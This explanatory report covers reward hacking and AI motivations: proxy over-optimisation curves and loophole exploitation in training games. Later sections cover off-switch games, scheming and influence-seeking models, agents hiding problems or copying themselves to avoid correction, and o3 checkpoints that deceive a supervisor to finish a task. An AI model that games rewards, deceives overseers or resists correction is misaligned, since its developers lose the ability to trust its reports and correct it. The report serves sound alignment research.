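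Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had results for only up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the original model, because its slope there is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised.

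Larger proxies withstood more optimisation, because β fell smoothly as their size grew. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but proxies of any size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter model started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

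Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, which developers use partly to prevent over-optimisation, did not improve gold scores when they compared policies at the same divergence. Its effect was equivalent to stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Noise makes gains smaller, and extrapolation makes them reverse

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy will then average 1 point above the mean gold score, and answers that score 4 points above will average 2 points above. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but the average gold score still rises with the proxy score.

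The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers in the comparisons. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length itself, and training the policy on this proxy then makes answers longer than is useful. They think noise mainly lowers α and this kind of extrapolation mainly accounts for β. This is a reasonable reading of the curves, but the experiment didn't isolate the two causes.

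If extrapolation is the problem, fresh comparisons on the policy's new answers should help. Gao and colleagues work out by how much. Suppose developers split the distance d into k equal rounds and refit the proxy before each one. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

In the example above, the formula predicts that using two rounds instead of one would raise the gain at d = 4.48 from 1.79 to about 3.0. The formula must fail for large k, because it implies that the gain grows without limit.

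The experiment also leaves out the mistakes people make when labelling, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. The gold and proxy models were also similar networks, so they may have shared blind spots that a human reader would not have.

### What later work confirmed and changed

Direct preference optimisation and similar methods also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

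Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Under their rule, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. The logarithm appears because the best of n draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, and M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, the data would limit the gain to 3.9 standard deviations with a thousand comparisons and 5.4 with a million, an increase of 38%.

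Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Over this range √ln M is almost a linear function of ln M, so the result is better evidence of steeply diminishing returns than of the exact formula, though statistical tests did favour √ln M for the two larger proxies. The pattern also held, slightly less closely, when noise changed a third of the labels. The study used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning, but it didn't train a policy or use human labels.

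Their theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. The proof uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected true reward, given the comparison data. Optimising that proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. Gains reverse because real reward models give confident scores to answers about which the data provide little information.

### Objective mismatch

Developers of real chat models have no gold score. They can check the reward model's accuracy on comparisons it hasn't seen, the reward during training, and the finished model's results on evaluations. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) use the term "objective mismatch" to describe how these measures can fail to improve together. They say that engineers commonly assume a model is improving as long as its reward is rising, and that nobody has shown this to be true.

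Reward models typically reach at most 60 to 75% accuracy on held-out comparisons, partly because people disagree with one another. Even high accuracy can mislead, because it is measured on the answers in the test set, and training changes which answers the policy writes. Suppose a reward model is right about 76% of ordinary pairs but only 20% of pairs that include a very long answer. If those pairs make up 1% of the test set, its accuracy is 75.4%. If training then makes answers longer until half of all pairs include a very long one, accuracy falls to 48%, worse than chance, while the average reward keeps rising.

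Lambert and Calandra mention a chat version of Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. They see needless refusals, hedging and wordiness as signs that reward models overvalue unhelpful phrases. That is plausible, but their position paper doesn't trace this refusal to a particular reward model. Held-out results still have some value. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal held-out loss withstood optimisation about equally well, whether they reached that loss through more data or a larger network.

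### Gaming a written reward

Systems also exploit hand-written rewards, even though these have no training data to stray from. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes 2022 work in which Pan and colleagues wrote imperfect rewards by hand for nine settings, and training led to reward hacking in five of them. Sometimes the true reward rose along with the hand-written proxy and then suddenly collapsed.

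AI Safety Gridworlds is a set of small grid games from 2017 for studying such failures. In some of the games, the designers wrote two scores: an observed reward that the agent can learn from, and a hidden score for what they actually want. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the games into text for language models. They first tested four large models without any training on the games. They then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in four of the games. These are some of the average scores:

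| Game and model | Trained on the game? | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini | No | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering, GPT-5-mini | No | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Boat Race, GPT-5-mini | No | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking | No | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Absent Supervisor, Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race, Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | about 22 | about 0 |

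The results without training are weaker evidence than they look. In Absent Supervisor, a model can take a shortcut across a forbidden area, and the observed reward includes the penalty for this only when a supervisor is present. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so the observed and hidden scores would differ even if a model paid no attention to the supervisor. The prompts also didn't mention the goal. When the researchers told one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so it had failed partly because it didn't know the task. Good scores can also be accidental. In a game about interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for something to collect.

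The results after training are more convincing, because the small models showed no such gap beforehand. In Boat Race, the agent is meant to go round a track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Finer credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and a bonus for varied outputs all failed to help in the games where the researchers tried them.

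Çağatan and Zhao call this a failure of exploration, since the models settle into a high-reward routine before they complete a lap. Judging by their figures, the reward seems to be at fault too. The model that completed laps had an observed reward of 24.1, and the ones that went back and forth received about 22. Because this difference is so small, training only weakly favours laps, however well the agent explores.

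In Island Navigation the two scores are identical, yet most of the smaller models still learned to walk into the water. Drowning early incurs fewer step penalties than wandering for a long time, but reaching the goal would have earned far more reward. The reward was therefore right, and training failed to find the best policy. Anyone diagnosing a bad result has to distinguish this failure from a flawed reward, because rewriting the reward would fix only the latter. The study reports average scores but not how often models exploited a flaw, and the largest model's runs on Absent Supervisor and Boat Race stopped before training had settled.

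*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, trained language models on four "vulnerability games", each with a deliberate loophole. Models could exploit the loopholes by behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests, copying text to do well on an automatic metric, overstating how often they were right, or editing a field that held their own score. They often learned to do so. Their ordinary task performance sometimes stayed the same or even improved, so a developer who monitored only that would have missed the problem. The habits spread to other models trained on the first model's outputs. In several cases, they were harder to remove when learned through reinforcement learning than through imitation.

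It is less clear how far such habits carry over to other tasks. An earlier abstract of *Capability Oriented Training Induced Alignment Risk* described them as generalisable skills that models "consistently" learn. The conference version, which is safer to rely on, says "often" and calls the transfer structured but limited.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* stresses that models can exploit loopholes even when the reward function is correct. In the case of the editable score field, the formula may be exactly what the designers want, but training uses whatever number is in the field. None of these results settles whether a model that games a reward wants the reward.

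### How good does a proxy have to be?

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy reward is safe to optimise, however training proceeds. They call a proxy hackable with respect to the true reward if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no two policies allow this, the proxy is unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out one room can never reverse the owner's preference between two outcomes. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer to have the two rooms clean.

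Coarse scores can fail in the same way. A proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is hackable, because it gives the attic and bedroom together a higher score than the kitchen alone (2 against 1), even though they are really worth less (2.5 against 3).

These proxies are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also choose at random whether to clean a room. The first proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on this proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. The second policy is worse for the owner but scores higher on the proxy, so the proxy is now hackable.

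Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can choose actions with any probabilities, some change of policy will raise the expected return under the proxy and lower it under the true reward, unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them treats all policies as equal. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. When the two sets of weights rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other, and freely adjustable probabilities always allow that change. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. If the set of policies is finite, however, there are always proxies that differ from the true reward and avoid the problem.

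The theorem applies to both hand-written and learned rewards, and Skalse and colleagues infer that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so can't be safely optimised. The first claim follows, but the second is too strong, as their own caveats show. Their definition counts every pair of policies, including pairs that training would never pass through, and doesn't distinguish a tiny loss from a disaster. It also counts harmless cases. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would rank washing one more plate above solving climate change, but there is no need to worry that training will move the robot from solving climate change to washing the extra plate.

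*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes it that way. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. Reward hacking means that optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The choice of definition affects when optimisation counts as reward hacking. In the best-of-n example above, with the original model as the base policy, the gold score starts falling at a divergence of 6.25 but drops below its starting point only after 25. Between those points, further optimisation lowers the gold score but is not yet reward hacking under the *Correlated Proxies* definition.

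### Which failures belong to learned rewards

Unlike a written reward, a learned reward can depart from what its designers intended it to compute, because the fitted function can give outputs unlike its training data scores that its judges would reject. A written reward still gives the number its designers specified in unfamiliar situations, but that number may no longer reflect the goal. For example, a reward for crossing arrow tiles measures a boat's progress when the boat goes round the track, but not when it rocks back and forth.

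If a policy starts to write strange answers that score highly, developers can show those answers to the people who supplied the original comparisons. If those people dislike the answers, the reward model has extrapolated badly, and adding the new comparisons to its training data should help. If they like the answers, the reward model has predicted their judgement correctly, and that judgement is the flawed proxy. The second problem arose in an early experiment where a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, and more labels from the same camera angle would only have reinforced the mistake.

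Gao and colleagues' curves describe only the first kind of error. Any reward can also be affected by goals the designers left out, judges' mistakes, loopholes in the environment and scores that the system can edit. A larger reward model won't remove these problems.

### A robot that isn't sure what people want

Some researchers think the underlying mistake is to give a system any reward that it treats as final. They propose that the system instead stay uncertain about what people want and treat their actions as evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how this approach could make a robot accept being switched off. The game is an example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what that reward is.

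A robot can take an action without consulting a person, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to press the off switch. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +2 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −3. Acting without consulting the person is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0 on average, the same as switching off. An informed person would allow the action when it is worth +2 and stop it when it is worth −3, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average. The robot therefore gains by letting the person control the off switch, although nobody gave it a rule to do so.

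Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The off switch is useful because the person's decision whether to use it carries information about the action. Lightning that was just as likely to turn the robot off would carry no such information, so the robot would not have this reason to allow it.

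The robot's incentive shrinks as it becomes more confident. People also make mistakes, so the last column below models a person who errs more often when less is at stake. This person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U)), which is 88% for the good action and 5% for the bad one.

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Act | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a fallible judge |
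|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 1.75 | 1.90 | 1.67 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.76 |

At 60%, even the fallible person is well worth asking. At 95%, the robot does better by its own estimate if it bypasses that person, who would too often block a good action. Sometimes anyone would want the robot to do this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes that a robot can't always trust the person to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the robot estimates people's preferences with a machine-learning model. If the person isn't fully rational, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone, but it isn't sufficient.

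The same table shows what a wrong prior does. Suppose the action is good only 60% of the time, but the robot believes it is good 95% of the time. It calculates an expected payoff of 1.75 for acting and 1.67 for deferring to the fallible person, so it acts. The true average payoff of acting is 0, while deferring would have earned 1.00. The safeguard fails when the robot is confidently wrong, which is when people need it most.

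Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justified was less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. A robot with several sources of information might also disable the off switch, learn what it needs from another source and then decide for itself. As the robot learns, it loses the uncertainty that gave it a reason to defer.

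The off-switch argument also depends on the robot already aiming to maximise the person's utility. Someone still has to specify the prior and a model of how people's choices relate to what they want. If that model is wrong, more observation can make the robot confident in the wrong answer. Standard fitting led to a similar error in Marklund and colleagues' work, where it treated people's foresight as reward. The off-switch argument therefore moves the need for a correct specification to the rule for learning from people. This may still be an improvement, because such a rule can be roughly right without anyone having listed everything people value.

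To apply this idea to reward models, designers can train several and distrust the score where they disagree. Lambert and Calandra say that such ensembles partly reduce over-optimisation. One likely reason ensembles don't prevent it is that models fitted to the same comparisons can share an error. If every model overrates long answers, their scores will agree and the error will go unnoticed.

### Rewards that users correct along the way

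Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), propose a different way to keep an objective open to correction. They argue that rewards based on people's advance judgement of an action limit what an agent can achieve, because people won't reward a strategy whose merits they don't see. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure consequences in the world, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels.

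No single measurement captures what a user wants, so a neural network would choose and combine several. If someone asks to get fitter, the network might return a score based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would then be adjusted according to the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback at the top and grounded signals below. In this report's terms, the network's score is a learned objective that keeps changing while the agent trains.

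Suppose the fitness score is thousands of steps plus hours of sleep. A day with 8,000 steps and 7 hours of sleep scores 15. The agent then finds that persuading the user to strap the tracker to a dog raises the steps to 20,000 and the score to 27. The user is no fitter and reports this, so the network reduces the weight on steps. Silver and Sutton's own example is an agent that maximises paperclips. They suggest that signs of human concern could change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another, but accept that it offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

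Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of this kind of agent, raises two objections. The first is that user feedback only chooses among rewards built from measurable signals, and switching between them cleverly doesn't help if a very capable agent would do something terrible in pursuit of each one. An agent that maximises fitness scores might coerce its user into exercising, and one that maximises reported satisfaction might manipulate or threaten its user into reporting satisfaction.

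Byrnes agrees that noticing bad behaviour and adjusting the reward works now and will for a while, but his second objection is that an agent that is good at planning will treat a coming correction as one more obstacle. In the fitness example, the agent expects to lose 12 points a day once the user finds out about the dog, so hiding the dog is worth 12 points a day. A more capable agent could hide much more, or copy itself somewhere that its developers can't reach. Developers would then see fewer problems and might conclude that they had solved them.

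The first objection is less well supported than the second. It rests on examples, and nobody has shown that every reward of this kind leads to disaster. Skalse and colleagues' theorem gives it some support, since any proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can mislead, but whether it misleads badly depends on which policy training finds. Byrnes's argument also concerns future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, unlike current language models, which learn much of theirs by imitating human text. He himself thinks a safe reward for such agents probably exists, but says nobody has found one yet.

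The second objection points to a real gap. Silver and Sutton explain how feedback would change the reward, but not why an agent maximising its current reward would allow the change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot has a reason to accept correction, because it treats a correction as information about the objective it has had all along. Silver and Sutton could build something similar by making the user's feedback the agent's overall objective, an interpretation they mention in a footnote. The agent would then have a reason to accept a change in how it weighs steps and sleep, but also a reason to influence the feedback. The designers would therefore need a way to tell a satisfied user from one whom the agent had persuaded to report satisfaction.

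## What the trained system itself comes to pursue

Byrnes's objection about correction assumes that a capable agent will try to maximise its reward. Training doesn't guarantee this. It adjusts a system's parameters so that its behaviour scores well, and a system can score well by seeking the reward, by seeking something that accompanied the reward in training, or without seeking anything. These systems may behave identically in training but very differently afterwards.

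### When a system has an objective of its own

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish the objective used to train a system from the goal, if any, that the system pursues. They call the learning algorithm the base optimiser and the score it optimises the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected return. Training may produce a network that runs its own search, comparing possible plans or outputs by some internal criterion and picking the best. Such a network is a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion is its mesa-objective. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores in training.

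By this definition, behaviour alone can't show that a system has an objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; the person who designed it did the searching. Most image classifiers don't search either. A chess program that compares possible moves does, and a neural network could learn to do something similar. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a game-playing agent whose designers built a search over predicted future states into the network. Other researchers have shown that networks can learn optimisation algorithms from data, so training might produce a network with its own search and objective even if nobody intended it.

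Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from a system's behaviour. Everything has one, but it may be uninformative. For example, a bottle cap's could assign 1 to doing what a bottle cap does and 0 to anything else.

A gap between the base objective and what the designers want is an outer alignment problem. The hospital software that predicted spending had this problem. A gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective is an inner alignment problem, which can arise even when the base objective matches what the designers want.

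Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, predict behaviour using a looser notion that doesn't require an internal search. For them, a system has a motivation to get X if something in it favours actions that the system believes will lead to X. One system can have many motivations, including ones as small as closing every bracket it opens in a program. The looser notion is easier to test, because researchers can change what a system believes about X and see whether its actions change. The stricter notion may also exclude some systems that have coherent goals, since Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear whether a system needs to search in order to have one.

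### Different goals with the same training score

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze. All the doors in training are red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things could take the same steps and earn the same reward in every training maze, so a score based on behaviour in those mazes can't distinguish them. In a maze with a blue door and a red vase, the door-seeker goes to the door and the red-seeker to the vase.

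Adding more varied mazes to the training set helps, though adding only a few may not help much. If 10 of 1,000 training mazes have a blue door and a red vase, a system that seeks doors averages a reward of 1, and one that seeks red objects averages 0.99. Training favours the door-seeking system by only 0.01 per maze, and the red-seeking system could remove that difference by learning an exception for blue doors.

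In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. The best-known case is an agent that Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained on CoinRun, a platform game. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that the agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. The two behaviours earn the same reward until someone moves the coin. This doesn't show that the agent had a mesa-objective, since running to the right could have been a simple reflex.

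Classifiers have the same problem, although no goals are involved. Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that a pneumonia classifier had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray rather than features of the disease. To see why training encourages this, suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 30% of the images from one show pneumonia, against 1% from the other. A classifier that predicts the overall pneumonia rate, 15.5%, for every image has a logarithmic loss of 0.43. If it learns only to recognise the hospital, and predicts each hospital's rate for its images, its loss falls to 0.33, but this cue would be useless at a third hospital.

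Maier and colleagues argue against assuming that a trained model satisfies its stated objective, and their argument applies to all these cases. The red-seeker is an example of estimation error, since the training mazes didn't reveal the rule. The argument establishes that the model will fall short of the objective, but not how. An agent that seeks doors a little clumsily and an agent that seeks red things both fall short, but only the second would walk past a blue door to get to a red vase.

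One unintended goal can persist however varied the training data is. Adding mazes with blue doors exposes an agent that seeks red, but an agent that seeks reward itself, and correctly predicts what will earn it, gets the maximum score in every maze the designers could add. If the reward is flawed, this agent can score higher than one with the intended goal.

### Turner's argument about reward

It may seem obvious that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it usually won't. The argument has four steps:

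1. Reward acts on a system by changing its parameters, which makes some actions more likely in some situations.
2. A system can earn reward without representing reward. While a robot is putting rubbish in a bin, its computations are probably about rubbish and bins.
3. Training mainly builds on the computations that already guide the rewarded actions.
4. Training will therefore mainly build computations about rubbish and bins, and the system need not come to seek reward.

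Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. People might be reward optimisers about pizza, for example, if they would choose the pleasure of eating it over the pizza itself. Turner accepts that some agents will value reward to a degree, but expects reward to be a secondary motive.

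Suppose the robot's trainer gives rewards by pressing a button, and the robot works out what the button does. Turner questions whether the robot would then press the button itself. Its past rewards have strengthened a tendency to put rubbish away, and pressing the button would train it to keep pressing the button and leave the rubbish where it is. If the robot plans ahead to get rubbish into bins, it has a reason not to press the button.

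Training that selects for high reward may produce systems that seek reward, but it also selects for pursuing whatever always accompanies reward in training, such as reaching the door or reaching something red. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly don't aim at it. Theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest reward, but only under conditions such as trying every action in every state, which would soon destroy a robot in the real world.

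The third step is the weakest. Turner has withdrawn an earlier claim that reward reinforces whatever computations preceded it, because the claim isn't true of policy gradients in general. The gradient changes any parameter whose adjustment would make the rewarded action more likely, including parameters that played no part in choosing that action.

A toy robot makes the disagreement easier to see. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of an action. Let the robot's log-odds of picking up a piece of rubbish be

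a × (rubbish in view) + b × (belief about reward).

Rubbish in view counts as 1. The belief counts as 1 if the robot expects a reward for picking up the rubbish, −1 if it expects a reward for leaving it, and 0 if it has no concept of reward. In training, a robot that correctly expects the reward has log-odds of a + b, so only the sum of a and b affects its score.

| a | b | Picks up rubbish in training | Picks it up when it expects a reward for leaving it |
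|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% |

If the robot has no concept of reward, training can raise only a, and the result is the robot Turner describes. If it has the concept from the start, and a and b both start at 0, policy gradients raise them equally. The result therefore depends heavily on which concepts the system has before reinforcement learning begins. Pretraining exposes language models to text about reward, a case Turner's essay explicitly left unanalysed.

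### Planning and the learned algorithm

Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy gradients, which train a policy without an explicit model of how the environment works. Other agents can predict the reward each plan would bring and choose the plan with the highest prediction. If such an agent predicts a reward of 5 for tidying the room and 100 for pressing its own reward button, it presses the button. Turner accepts that an agent built to maximise reward will do so, but doubts that we can learn much from such designs about systems produced by training. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports that the writer gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

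The limit is also less clear than it looks, because "model-free" describes how designers train a system, and the trained network may still have learned to predict and plan. Language models learn from text written by people who plan, so they could bring that ability to reinforcement learning. But this doesn't show that a learned planner will plan to get reward, since it may plan to get rubbish into bins instead.

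A more serious objection concerns cases where training rewards something other than doing the task. Suppose two models can each solve 80 of 100 programming problems, and the checker has loopholes in 5 of the other 20. A model whose goal is to solve the problems earns 80, and one whose goal is reward earns 85. Turner's reply about selection assumed that reward and success at the task went together, which is rarely quite true. However, the reward-seeking model gains only if it finds the loopholes, and being willing to use them earns nothing extra if it never tries them.

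By 2025 language models were exploiting such loopholes often, and many readers took this as evidence against Turner's argument. That December, Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers two phenomena. In the first, a model finds an unintended way to do what the designers specified, for example by writing the expected answers to a set of tests into its code. In the second, a model pursues the reward itself, for example by overwriting its reward function or searching for whatever input will get the highest score. Turner's argument concerned only the second. In one Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards tampering, the model changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

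That reply is logically right, but the line between the two is sometimes unclear. A model told to make a function run faster might overwrite the timer so that it always reads 0. One can call the timer part of the reward or merely an input to it. Turner has also conceded that direct reward-seeking now seems more likely than it did in 2022, partly because language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning starts.

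### Several motivations, equal reward

Mallen and Shlegeris offer a way to compare these predictions. In their model, a motivation gains influence over a system's behaviour to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. They consider a coding model whose reward adds the number of tests it passes to a reward model's score. Three kinds of motivation could do as well as possible in such training:

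- A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something that directly causes selection. Reward-seekers are one example. Influence-seekers, which want their own motivations to keep shaping the system's behaviour after release, are another.
- A schemer wants something that selection makes possible later. If it wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run, it behaves well in training in order to be in a position to make them.
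- A kludge is a mixture of narrower motivations, such as passing tests in programming tasks and pleasing the reward model in conversation, which together earn the highest reward.

The list leaves out the intended motivation because a model with that motivation doesn't earn the highest reward when the reward is flawed. Training can still produce it, since training rarely pushes a system all the way to the highest possible reward. The motivations a model is likely to start with therefore also affect which ones it ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to updating a prior probability on evidence.

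If each motivation is treated as a single output, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives a rough sense of the balance between them. Suppose reward-seeking starts with a probability of 1% and the intended motivation with 99%, and reward-seeking earns 0.05 more reward per task. The probability of reward-seeking then rises to 11% with β at 0.02, 60% at 0.01 and 99.6% at 0.005. A small flaw in the reward may therefore matter little under light training but a great deal under heavy training.

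Several factors affect which motivation the model starts with, and they may favour different ones. Pretraining may favour the intended motivation, because developers can describe it clearly in the text a model reads. Simplicity may favour one general motivation over a long list of narrow ones, while speed may favour the narrow ones, since a model that works out what gets reward has to reason further before it acts. There are also far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward. This is an argument for expecting schemers, but it assumes that the chance of training producing a given kind of goal is roughly proportional to how many such goals there are.

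Developers could tell some of these motivations apart by credibly offering a high reward for something harmful or useless. Mallen and Shlegeris expect a reward-seeker to accept, even if it knows that developers will then try to remove its reward-seeking. An influence-seeker would refuse in order to stay hidden. A model with the intended motivation would also refuse, so a refusal is hard to interpret.

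### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried to measure one of these motivations directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model during training, a test, or a monitor during deployment. This definition is broader than Turner's because it includes a model that wants the grader's approval only as a means to something else.

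Researchers could state the grader's preference in the prompt. In one example, a prompt asked a model for a random odd number but also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But a capable model may not believe such a statement, or may recognise that it is being tested and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the belief through training. They described a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards a certain coding style, and had a language model expand this description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. They then trained the model under study to predict this text, as in pretraining. The documents described what each party preferred but never how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

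Early tests showed that teaching a model what one party wants wasn't enough to show whose preference it follows. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a particular style, reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model might adopt the grader's style because it infers that users want it too. To separate the two preferences, the researchers trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader wants style X and users want style Y, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference in how often the two copies use style X shows whose preference has more effect.

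They usually measured this difference in log-odds. For the toy robot it would be 2b, which is 0, 4 and 8 for the three rows of the table, even though all three robots scored the same in training.

### The o3 results

The main subjects were four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues started with three neutral choices in Python code: two ways of building a list, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. They compared four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law) in all six possible pairs. Covering every choice and pair, with the preferences in both directions, took 36 fine-tuned versions of each checkpoint, which they tested on 14 sets of coding tasks.

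Averaged over the 14 sets, the grader's gap over each of the three other parties grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The estimated probability that it had grown was 1.000 in each case. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. But on one set of coding tasks built around moral dilemmas, the estimated probability that the grader's gap over users had grown was 0.17.

A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped the two demands. The researchers then gave the models a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the access they needed, the models had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so they could finish only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often they broke it in about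 300 attempts per condition.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In a published example, the late checkpoint recalled both parties' preferences in its written reasoning, described its plan as "explicit deception", and then carried it out. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

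The late checkpoint's 87% rate of breaking the promise was about the same as before it had seen any documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion didn't make it less honest. But the rate fell to 9% when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task done. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that this is because all the documents discuss honesty, which would make the model more honest whatever it believes about the grader.

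### Checking the method on other models

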